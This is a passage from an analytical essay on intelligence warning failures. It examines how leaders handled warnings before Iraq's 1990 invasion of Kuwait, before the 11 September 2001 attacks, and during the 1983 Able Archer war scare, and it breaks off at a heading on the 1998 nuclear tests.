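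Iraq would have needed a convincing army on the border even if it only wanted to frighten Kuwait into paying, so counting tanks could not show whether it would invade. On 21 July the sceptics had a better reason to doubt an invasion, because the armoured units had arrived without the supply units they would need for a campaign. But Iraq began to build a supply site near the border on 23 July, and by 27 July the Republican Guard's supply columns were moving south. On 29 July Iraq switched on its air defence radars, according to an air force chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon website. Artillery moved into forward positions on 1 August.

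Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, had the job of alerting leaders to threats that other analysts might miss. About a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, he concluded that it would attack, and he issued warnings in late July and on 1 August. For *When Will We Listen?*, an Air War College paper, Mitzel (1997) interviewed Allen about why he had not persuaded the national security team. Allen had relied mainly on satellite pictures. He thought the Iraqi force was much larger than it needed to be to seize Kuwait's share of the Rumaylah oil field, the limited operation that some officials expected. The size of the force was good evidence against a small land grab but weaker evidence against a bluff, because a large force would also be useful for bluffing.

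Mitzel argues that Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press should have made invasion look almost certain by 17 July. That is probably an overstatement. In April Saddam had threatened to "make fire eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq, and no war followed. An analyst who treated every such threat as a plan would have raised many false alarms. Saddam's words became much stronger evidence of a coming invasion when Iraqi divisions began to move.

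The American ambassador, April Glaspie, met Saddam on 25 July. He told her that Iraq would have to respond if the United States publicly humiliated it, however illogical and self-destructive that might be. In hindsight this was a clear warning that he might act against his own interests. At the time it could also have seemed like bargaining, since he presented war as something Washington could still avoid.

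Most officials preferred the second reading because an invasion made no sense to them. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that no one could have foreseen it from a realistic calculation of Saddam's interests. Zeira had dismissed an Egyptian attack in 1973 for much the same reason. According to a CIA paper on analytical methods, analysts also assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. This assumption was so widely shared that they rarely examined it. Throughout the year before the invasion, the CIA repeated its forecast that Iraq would not start a war soon.

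Arab leaders reinforced the mistake. They believed that one Arab state would not invade another, and as late as 31 July King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt assured Washington that Saddam was only blustering. Kuwait had stood down part of its army on 26 July because it expected oil talks to succeed. The Americans naturally gave weight to the judgement of neighbours who knew Saddam and had most to lose. But these leaders' judgements were not independent, since they shared the same belief about how Arab states behaved.

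### Internal Look and the quick reply

On 24 July the United States sent refuelling aircraft to the United Arab Emirates for an exercise meant to show concern and support. Any larger move to protect Kuwait would have needed the cooperation of governments that did not expect a war. Baker recalled that most American allies privately worried that Washington would overreact.

On 31 July General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander of US Central Command, briefed the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on deployment options. The next day Central Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency declared a "clear and immediate threat", the first time any American command or agency had used the top level of the warning scale before a conflict began. Less than a day later Iraqi troops crossed the border and took the capital within hours.

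The invasion ended the argument over intent, and the response became much faster. The United Nations Security Council condemned the invasion on 2 August by 14 votes to none. Schwarzkopf presented military options to President George Bush the same day. On 3 August Pentagon planners submitted a draft strategy, whose four goals Bush announced on 5 August. On 6 August the Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions. That day Schwarzkopf and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, flew to Jiddah to ask King Fahd of Saudi Arabia to accept American forces, and he agreed.

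Four days after the invasion, the United States had a policy, a sanctions resolution and a country willing to host its troops. The first fighter aircraft landed two days later. The 16 days of warning before the invasion had led only to an exercise with refuelling aircraft and a higher level of alert.

Earlier planning helps explain the speed. In the late 1980s Central Command's main war plan still concerned a Soviet invasion of Iran, and Schwarzkopf wanted something more realistic. In August 1989 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a scenario in which Iraq invaded Kuwait, and by the end of the year Central Command had accepted it as the basis for a large exercise, Internal Look. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder and the Roots of Desert Storm* (2026) describes the mock command centre in Florida where Schwarzkopf's staff worked through the scenario from 20 to 28 July 1990,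 while real Iraqi divisions gathered.

The exercise tested how forces would fight and how the command would supply them under a new version of Operations Plan 1002, a plan for defending the Arabian peninsula. Earlier plans had assumed that for the first month, the threat of American and Saudi air attacks on Iraq's long supply lines would deter an advance. In the exercise, six Iraqi divisions still pushed 124 miles into Saudi Arabia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

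Schwarzkopf therefore had a recently examined plan when he briefed the president. His intelligence staff also had a list of Iraqi targets, which the Joint Chiefs had requested on 20 July. Planners could do this work without believing that Iraq would invade, while analysts still disputed whether it would. In November 1989, as the exercise was taking shape, the agency that wrote its scenario had forecast that Iraq was unlikely to take military action against Kuwait.

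The plan did little for Kuwait because it was designed to defend Saudi Arabia. It also needed Saudi consent, which King Fahd gave only after the invasion had shown him what Iraq was prepared to do. The United States and its partners then had to fight a large war to liberate Kuwait. According to the Department of Defense's *The Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, they completed the liberation seven months after the invasion.

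### What held the leaders back

Mistaken assumptions are the most obvious explanation, and a good one for most of both crises. Until 4 October 1973, Israeli leaders were told that war was unlikely, and they generally believed it. In July 1990, analysts and Arab leaders told senior American officials the same. Better reasoning could have helped in both cases. Zeira's staff might have asked whether Sadat could fight a limited war without new bombers, and the CIA whether Saddam's war debts gave him a motive to start another war.

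But the assumption had weakened by 5 October, and the Israelis still did not call up the reserves. By then they were relying on the regular army to hold. By the next morning almost everyone at Meir's meeting accepted that an attack was coming, but Dayan still wanted a smaller call-up because he feared Israel would look like the aggressor. More evidence of Sadat's intentions would not have removed that objection.

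Leaders had some reason to fear provoking the other side, or seeming to. Iraqi leaders cited Kuwait's appeal to the United Nations, and moves in the US Congress towards sanctions, as proof that foreigners were interfering in an Arab dispute. Israel needed American supplies. But restraint meant to prevent war failed in both cases. Two wars are not enough to show that restraint always fails, because crises in which it succeeds usually end without an attack and get less study.

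The earlier false alarm does a lot to explain why Israel waited, because it was recent and expensive and had made Zeira look right. The United States also waited in 1990, without any close equivalent. Saddam's threats against Israel that April may have taught some officials to discount his language, but the United States had not paid for a needless mobilisation.

A lack of easy responses explains the delay over Kuwait better than it explains Israel's. Israel could have mobilised part of its reserves before 6 October, as the Agranat Commission later said it should have. It did take smaller steps, and Dayan's additional brigade proved valuable on the Golan Heights. But these steps made the remaining risk seem acceptable while the regular army was still far too weak. In 1990 the United States had fewer options. Refuelling aircraft in the Emirates could not stop an invasion of Kuwait, and sending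 ground troops required an invitation from Kuwait, which was standing down part of its own army and showed no sign of giving one.

When Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, Britain acted sooner, sending troops there before any invasion began. Mitzel treats this as proof that the British had judged Iraq correctly, but no invasion followed, so it may equally have been a false alarm. If Bush had sent troops to Kuwait in July 1990 and Saddam had not invaded, many of the officials who expected a bluff would have continued to believe he was bluffing.

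## Why did months of warning before 11 September 2001 bring so little action?

On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Almost 3,000 people died. American officials had strategic warning, because they had expected an al-Qaeda attack for months. But they had very little tactical warning and did not know when, where or how the attack would come. Unlike in 1973 and 1990, there was no massed army to watch.

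Five days after President George W. Bush took office, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote a memo asking for an urgent meeting of the "principals", the cabinet-level officials responsible for national security. The count below starts that day.

| Date in 2001 | Event | Days since the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Clarke asks for a principals' meeting | 0 |
| 7 March | Deputies first discuss his proposals | 41 |
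| 30 April | Full deputies' committee discusses al-Qaeda | 95 |
| 7 June | Officials circulate a draft strategy | 133 |
| 28 June | Clarke predicts a major attack in July | 154 |
| 6 August | Bush reads about a possible attack in the United States | 193 |
| 4 September | Principals meet on al-Qaeda | 222 |
| 11 September | Attacks | 229 |

The warning period could be counted from as early as July 1995. That month, the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation as vulnerable, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report.

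### 222 days to a meeting

Clarke wanted the principals to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a smaller problem that alarmists had exaggerated. He also wanted decisions on covert aid to the Northern Alliance, which was fighting bin Laden's Taliban hosts in Afghanistan, and on a response to al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000.

Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, did not respond directly to the memo. Under President Bill Clinton, Clarke had reported straight to the principals. Rice made his group report through a committee of their deputies, as every other group did, and the Senate had not yet confirmed some of those deputies when they first discussed his proposals. Clarke testified that reporting through the deputies slowed the work "enormously, by months", according to a transcript in the National Security Archive's *Bush Administration's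 First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* (2005). He said the deputies had finished by July, but the principals had a full calendar and many were on holiday in August.

Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, thought Clinton's policies "had run out of gas" and wanted a new strategy that also covered Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to the 9/11 Commission, Clarke objected that the principals had met on Iraq and Sudan without waiting for a regional review. He also thought the new draft was much the same as his own proposals. Rice's reasons explain why a new policy took months to write, but not why the principals could not meet once in the meantime to decide how serious the threat was. Clarke's explanation, in testimony transcribed by CNN, was that the administration considered terrorism important but not urgent.

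A faster review probably would not have prevented the attacks. A commissioner asked Clarke if there was the remotest chance that adopting all his recommendations in January would have done so, and he answered "No". Most of his proposals concerned Afghanistan, and one of the future hijackers had already been in the United States for a year. Rice expected the new strategy to take about three years to work. Much of the summer's argument was about an armed drone, which could not fly until engineers had it ready. When the principals finally met, they approved the strategy with little discussion. Officials still had to find the money for it, and Bush had not signed it when the attacks came.

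### Alarm abroad

While the deputies debated, threat reports increased sharply. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* takes its title from CIA director George Tenet's description of that summer. Between 20 January and 10 September, Bush's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden. On 28 June Clarke told Rice that analysts at four agencies agreed with him that a major attack was likely in July.

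Officials acted quickly overseas. On 21 June US Central Command put its troops in six countries on the highest level of protection. The Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen after a specific threat. Emergency teams stood ready to leave at four hours' notice. The CIA told its stations to press host governments to break up al-Qaeda cells, and the resulting operations involved 20 countries. Foreign governments detained several suspects, which may have averted attacks on two or three American embassies.

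Some officials doubted the reports. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered if bin Laden was merely studying American reactions. The Fourth of July, a date many had feared, passed quietly. By mid-July, new reports indicated that al-Qaeda had postponed its plans, perhaps for two months. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the surge in reporting had stopped, but he urged her to keep readiness high, unlike the analysts in 1968 who, Grabo found, relaxed as new indications dwindled. The attack came about two months after the reports of a postponement, though the commission could not establish whether the summer's reports were about the same plot.

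### Few orders at home

Agencies working overseas had dealt with such threats before and had what Clarke's deputy called a "playbook". Domestic agencies had none, and nobody told them to write one. On 5 July Clarke and the CIA briefed officials from the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FBI and other agencies. The officials understood that they could brief their superiors but could not send warnings to field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share with her field offices and never received one.

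The FAA urged airlines to "exercise prudence". It had given them a presentation that mentioned suicide hijackings but added that, fortunately, no group seemed to be considering them. Between May and the attacks, it held 27 security briefings for individual airlines, two of which covered hijacking overseas. It did not order tighter security at checkpoints or on board aircraft.

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts replied on 6 August with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda in Bush's briefings that year, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. The analysts wrote that bin Laden had wanted to attack the United States since 1997, and that recent activity was "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks". They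 added that the FBI was conducting about 70 related investigations.

Bush later called the article historical and said he had found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had simply repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody at the White House asked what the investigations involved. No interagency meeting followed. The less secret version that went to other senior officials the next day did not mention the hijackings or the investigations.

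Several leaders assumed someone else was handling the domestic threat, much as Kimmel and Short had each relied on the other's service in 1941. Rice and Hadley did not think it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies. Rice believed the FBI had told its 56 field offices to step up surveillance of suspected terrorists, but the bureau could find no such order. In April, it had asked the offices for information on Sunni extremists without mentioning a threat at home. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, assumed the FBI was doing what was necessary and did not ask what it was doing.

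### The hijackers and the flight student

The CIA had known about two of the hijackers since January 2000, when it tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia. It knew Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March 2000 it learned by cable that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not tell the FBI or put either man on the State Department's watch list. The officer who had followed the case had moved to other work, and those who opened the cable did nothing about it.

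On 11 June 2001 a CIA analyst and two FBI analysts met FBI agents in New York who were investigating the Cole bombing. One of the FBI analysts showed the agents photographs from Malaysia, and the agents asked why they had been taken. She had intelligence reports that would have interested the agents, but she believed restrictions on the reports prevented her from sharing them. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles but did not volunteer this information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

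The cable about Hazmi lay unused for about 17 months, until an FBI analyst working at the CIA found it on 21 August. She had been reviewing the Malaysian material in her free time, at the suggestion of a CIA colleague whom the summer's threats had worried. She saw at once what it meant. The FBI then handled the search as follows:

- 22 August: the immigration service confirmed that Mihdhar was back in the country.
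- 24 August: both men went on the watch list.
- 28 August: FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days.
- 11 September: the agent in charge of the search, who was working on his first counterterrorism lead, asked the Los Angeles office for help.

An experienced agent from the Cole investigation had offered to join the search. Headquarters refused because it believed that rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations kept him out. The commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules and that he could have taken part.

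The FBI's other lead was Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying who was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota. The Minneapolis office opened an investigation on 15 August, and the immigration service soon arrested him for overstaying his visa. The case agent suspected he was planning to hijack an aircraft. The agents could search his laptop only if they had evidence of a crime or of a link to a foreign power, which could include a terrorist organisation. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not think this was enough.

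Evidence linking Moussaoui to al-Qaeda already existed. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted al-Qaeda plotter who was already cooperating with American investigators, later recognised him from the training camps in Afghanistan. The FBI had asked Britain for information on 21 August, but Britain had not treated the request as a priority. When the FBI asked again after the attacks, the British took no more than two days to obtain intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp.

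In a July memo, an FBI agent in Phoenix had also suggested that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The managers at headquarters to whom he addressed it did not see it until after the attacks. The agents pursuing these leads did not connect them with the threat reports that were alarming senior officials, and most senior officials did not know about the leads. The FBI's acting director first heard of both Moussaoui and the search for Mihdhar on 11 September.

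### Was the warning too general to use?

Bush told the commission that he would have acted if his advisers had told him of an al-Qaeda cell in the United States. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, had felt sure something would happen, but he called the information "nebulous". Clarke himself testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens, perhaps hundreds, of thousands of terrorist warnings.

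Davis concluded that policymakers had received and believed a strategic warning but had not taken protective measures to match. Before the attacks, official and private studies had recommended tougher checks on air passengers and stricter enforcement of immigration law. Davis reported that some observers thought leaders had been unwilling to accept the expense and political damage of such measures.

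The 9/11 Commission listed steps that a serious review of suicide hijacking might have suggested:

- put more suspects on no-fly lists
- search the passengers whom the airlines' computer system already picked out as risks
- put air marshals on domestic flights
- strengthen cockpit doors
- warn crews that hijackers might not want to negotiate.

None of these measures required knowing the date of an attack or a suspect's name. Fitting stronger cockpit doors across the airline fleet would probably have taken longer than the 36 days between Bush's briefing and the attacks, but warning crews or searching selected passengers might have taken days.

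Under the act-or-wait rule, cheap measures such as these were worth taking even if a hijacking was unlikely. But the warning was not specific to aircraft. In March Clarke had told Rice that terrorists might use a truck bomb near the White House, and other reports concerned embassies and hostages. Protecting everything al-Qaeda might attack would have been very expensive, and aviation stands out partly because the attackers went on to use planes.

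The commission also described a method for narrowing the choice, which intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor to avoid surprise attacks: imagine how an enemy might attack, work out what signs the preparations would give, look for those signs, and build defences against the worst possibilities. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to aircraft. The commission believed that if it had, analysts would soon have seen that al-Qaeda's main difficulty was finding a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for, and the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have meant much more to the people who learned of them.

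The warning was too vague for officials to know which flight to stop, but it gave them good reason to look for more specific evidence, some of which the FBI already held.

### Dahl's theory and the plots that failed

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former navy intelligence officer, compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to prevent. According to a summary from START, a terrorism research consortium, he concludes that prevention needs precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it and act. He doubts that more imagination or better analysis is the main remedy for failures to prevent attacks. He told START that a decision-maker will not accept even a great piece of analysis without solid evidence.

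Much of what happened in 2001 fits his theory. The embassy in Yemen closed quickly after a specific threat, while vague threats at home changed little. The second condition was missing in the Moussaoui case. A Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters he was trying to stop someone "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center", and the agent there replied that this was not going to happen.

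But Dahl's theory leaves out how evidence reaches leaders. Nobody can say how receptive the FBI's acting director would have been to the Moussaoui case, because his staff never told him about it. The operations in 20 countries also fit the theory poorly, since the CIA ordered them in response to a general alarm. They may have prevented attacks whose details nobody in Washington knew.

Plots that the authorities stopped offer another test. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* covers 121 US plots and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. In a later report on the Department of Homeland Security, Dahl found that traditional law enforcement had prevented the vast majority of the unsuccessful attacks he examined, which supports his emphasis on detailed, local information.

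Counts of foiled plots are weaker evidence than they appear. Police arrest particular people for particular acts, so almost any plot they foil will involve precise information. If a terrorist gives up because the cockpit door is locked, there is no arrest to count. Official totals may also be too high. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) noted that groups studying terrorism trials had accused the government of exaggerating how many plots it had foiled.

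Ressam's arrest in December 1999 shows how general vigilance can help. An alert customs agent caught him bringing explosives across the border from Canada, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. Americans were already nervous about computer failures at the new year, and Jordanian police had just arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings in Jordan. The arrest led the television news for a week. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, passed information to other agencies, and local police and airport managers received intelligence of a kind they had never seen before.

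The commission thought publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might have derailed the plot. Tenet heard about the case on 23 August, 19 days before the attacks, in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no link to al-Qaeda and considered the case the FBI's responsibility, so he did not mention it to the White House.

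## How long did it take to recognise Soviet fear of attack in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear war against the Soviet Union in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed aircraft and went on alert. American officials had to work out whether Soviet leaders had feared a real attack. Aircraft can photograph tanks or a missile site, but analysts can only infer a belief from what people say and do. In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had not genuinely feared an attack. A presidential advisory board disputed this in February 1990, and historians still disagree about it.

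| Date | Event | Time since the Soviet alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 1983 | Soviet air units go on alert | 0 |
| 5 November 1983 | General Perroots advises against an American alert | 3 days |
| 18 November 1983 | Reagan writes that the Soviets fear attack | 16 days |
| May 1984 | Intelligence estimate finds no genuine fear | 6 months |
| 19 June 1984 | CIA director tells Reagan the fear may be genuine | 7½ months |
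| October 1985 | Gordievsky's full report circulates in Washington | 23 months |
| January 1989 | Perroots criticises the handling of the episode | 5 years 2 months |
| 15 February 1990 | Advisory board disputes the estimate | 6 years 3 months |
| October 2015 | Public release of the board's review | Almost 32 years |

The count starts with the Soviet alert because accounts differ on when the exercise began. Perroots remembered it starting on 3 November. A British report gave its dates as 2 to 11 November, but a letter to the journal *Survival*, reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), rejects those dates.

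### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in eastern Europe and, when these failed, an all-out attack. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the White House kept President Ronald Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

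Some features of the exercise were new that year. According to the British report, which the National Security Archive quoted in 2025, NATO had substantially changed the format of its nuclear messages. The staff also pretended to move from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years they had started at the highest stage. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* that some aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. In the weeks before, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence for related exercises.

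Soviet officers had a particular reason to be wary of exercises, because their own war plans often used them as cover for an attack. They had hidden preparations for the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia this way. Relations with the West were also unusually bad. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that war could come through miscalculation. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany that Soviet officials said could reach Moscow.

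### RYaN

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was already looking for signs of a Western first strike through a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said it began in 1981. By February 1983, some KGB posts abroad had been told to watch for signs of a surprise attack. The programme's planners discussed signs such as full car parks at government offices, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

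Analysts in Moscow also had a computer model that weighed 40,000 military, political and economic factors. According to Jones and colleagues, it calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power.

The programme could increase the fear it was meant to test, because KGB posts had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. Gordievsky said the London office ignored the requests until it saw that Moscow was serious, and then sent reports in the summer of 1983 that may have added to the alarm.

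Miles doubts that RYaN had much influence by November 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about RYaN "have yet to be taken". The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

### The general who did nothing

On the morning of 5 November, General Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, read in an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert three days earlier. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was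 loading weapons it had never carried before.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of his own forces, and Perroots advised him to wait because he thought the evidence was too thin. Perroots described the conversation in a January 1989 memorandum, which State Department historians printed in an *Editorial Note* in 2021.

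A second intercept report, issued on 2 December, said the alert had covered the whole Soviet 4th Air Army and included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The source was too sensitive for the information to be shared quickly. American warning staff also took a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. A weekend and the Soviet national holiday on 7 November had seemed to explain the lack of flights.

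Perroots's ignorance in 1983 may have been useful, whereas the commanders in Hawaii in 1941 might have done more if they had seen the intelligence held in Washington. Gordievsky later reported that Moscow's analysts expected the West to attack from a stage of alert called State Orange, which NATO was simulating when Minter asked his question. A real American alert could have looked like the start of that attack and made a Soviet strike more likely.

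Perroots admitted that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen all the intelligence. The advisory board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". In a reply to his memorandum, printed in the same *Editorial Note*, CIA officials wrote that Perroots worried that another officer might recommend an alert in similar circumstances unless Washington supplied a timely assessment.

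### The British warning and the American estimate

Gordievsky's reports reached Washington through Britain. The British ambassador, Oliver Wright, raised the danger with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. According to Jones and colleagues, the department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical account to discourage the British. Some Americans suspected that Britain was using the episode to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. Britain may well have wanted that, but the Americans could not tell from its motives whether the reports were true.

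The American estimate of May 1984 stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". American analysts treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda meant to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. They thought each unusual military step could be explained separately. They argued that a government expecting an attack would have alerted far more than selected air units.

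This last argument was reasonable, but the estimate did not specify what Soviet precautions analysts would have expected to see. It acknowledged uncertainty about how the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, made decisions, and said that analysts had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviets viewed recent NATO exercises. It still expressed confidence in its judgement, which a second estimate repeated in August.

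The State Department then asked for a less secret version of the May estimate to give to the NATO allies. That version left out every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet reaction, so governments that had taken part in the exercise did not learn from the document how the Soviets had responded.

### What Reagan believed

Reagan took Soviet fear of attack seriously before his intelligence agencies did. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. He and George Shultz, the secretary of state, had discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. The entry does not mention Able Archer, and his daily intelligence briefings had not mentioned the exercise while it was under way.

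Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, remembered a different reaction. In 1988 he told an interviewer that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that the United States "could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid. Reagan had concluded that he should not let it influence him in either case. Reagan's diary is better evidence of what he thought that month, because he wrote it at the time. But McFarlane was summarising many conversations, and Reagan may have wavered.

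On 19 June 1984 William Casey, the CIA's director, sent Reagan a memorandum that described "a rather stunning array of indicators" and was hard to reconcile with his own agencies' estimate. According to documents released by the National Security Archive, Casey argued that the Soviet measures were costly, which made the expressions of fear more likely to be genuine. For example, the Soviet army had kept back trucks that it normally lent for the harvest. Reagan was surprised and called the events "really scary".

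The decision that followed is hard to date. In January 1984 Reagan gave a speech that signalled a more conciliatory policy. McFarlane said neither Gordievsky's reports nor the war scare had caused the change. He said Reagan had long planned to rebuild American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. If he was right, the warning had little effect on the main American response.

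### Six years to a second look

After August 1984 the agencies did not assess the war scare again until Gordievsky fled to Britain in July 1985. His full report, with documents from KGB headquarters, circulated to a limited readership in Washington that October. It described Soviet fears that the United States might strike during an exercise. Gordievsky knew nothing of the air force alert, so his account was independent of the intercepts. But he had never believed that the West would attack, and he thought the alarm in Moscow might have been a ploy in internal politics.

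By 1988, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency accepted that some Soviet leaders had thought a surprise attack was possible even without a crisis. But according to the CIA officials who answered Perroots, a new national estimate that year reached broadly the same conclusions as in 1984.

Perroots had raised the subject with colleagues for six months after the exercise. He later directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, and when he retired in January 1989 he sent his memorandum to the CIA's director and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. The board's staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board reported to President George Bush on 15 February 1990.

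In its 1990 review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces had apparently been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. Elsewhere it wrote more cautiously that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It accepted that some of its evidence had not been available in 1984. It mainly criticised the 1984 intelligence estimates for offering a single interpretation and explaining away the facts that did not fit. It wanted analysts to set out the alternatives and compare the risks of being wrong about each.

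Leaders applying the act-or-wait rule need that comparison. Reagan's advisers heard that the Soviet fear was propaganda. If they had heard instead that genuine fear was unlikely but would be extremely dangerous, they would have had a reason to adjust later exercises.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The board and the scholars who agree with it rely mostly on what Soviet forces did. Besides the alert, Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights around the exercise, and helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet air forces suspended other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Jones and colleagues stress that only the board's staff had access to all the American files.

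Miles objects that most of this is Western evidence about what people in Moscow thought. He used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, Soviet papers and interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew the exercise scenario beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers also listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.

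The Politburo met on 15 November and dealt only with domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, so Miles thinks it would have met over a suspected nuclear attack too. The General Staff had also not resisted when an officer dismissed a false satellite warning of American missiles that September. Several senior Soviet officers and diplomats later said that nobody had expected an attack. Miles traces the story of a near-disaster largely to Gordievsky, who described an urgent KGB telegram that no researcher has found.

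These records make it unlikely that the Politburo was considering a pre-emptive strike. They are weaker evidence about the armed forces, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and the retired officers had reason to deny panicking. Miles also argues that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. But elsewhere he dates the nuclear part to 7–11 November, which would mean the alert covered its first two days.

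The release of the board's review in 2015 made Perroots's decision public. His own memorandum, which described nuclear preparations in the 4th Air Army, became public in February 2021. Miles did not change his mind, and a month later he published another article, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. In 2025 the State Department removed the 15 pages containing the memorandum from its official history, after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. The National Security Archive republished the pages that November, along with a CIA paper that could not establish how far the scare reflected real fear and how far Soviet officials had used it for their own ends.

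The Archive also pointed to a confidential Soviet military article from February 1984, in which a colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for real aggression. The newer documents strengthen the case that parts of the Soviet military were worried and took nuclear precautions, but none shows that the Politburo believed an attack was coming.

### Why nobody looked sooner

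Perroots wrote that he had "a couple of very highly classified bits of intelligence" about a disaster that never happened. There were no casualties to explain and no public demand for an inquiry. Israel's commission on the 1973 war reported the year after it. The CIA reviewed its work on Cuba within weeks of the missile crisis, which also ended without war but had frightened people around the world. Hardly anyone outside the intelligence services knew about the 1983 Soviet alert. The review happened largely because Perroots was senior enough to ask for it and still cared five years later.

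The peaceful outcome did not settle the argument either, because each side could take it as support for its own view. When an army attacks, analysts who called its movements a bluff learn that they were wrong. But the absence of war in 1983 could mean either that the Soviets were bluffing or that they were afraid and the Americans happened not to provoke them.

American analysts also knew that NATO had no plan to attack, so a Soviet fear of attack seemed absurd to them. The board called it a grave error to assume that Soviet leaders shared that knowledge. Many of those leaders had lived through Germany's surprise invasion of 1941.

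Some precautions made sense whichever interpretation was right. By spring 1984 some American officials thought it wise to tell the Soviets about nuclear exercises in advance. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer to a different time of year, away from the 7 November holiday, so that analysts could tell whether Soviet aircraft were grounded for the holiday or being held ready for war.

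## What did the nuclear tests of 1998 show about warning and deliberation?

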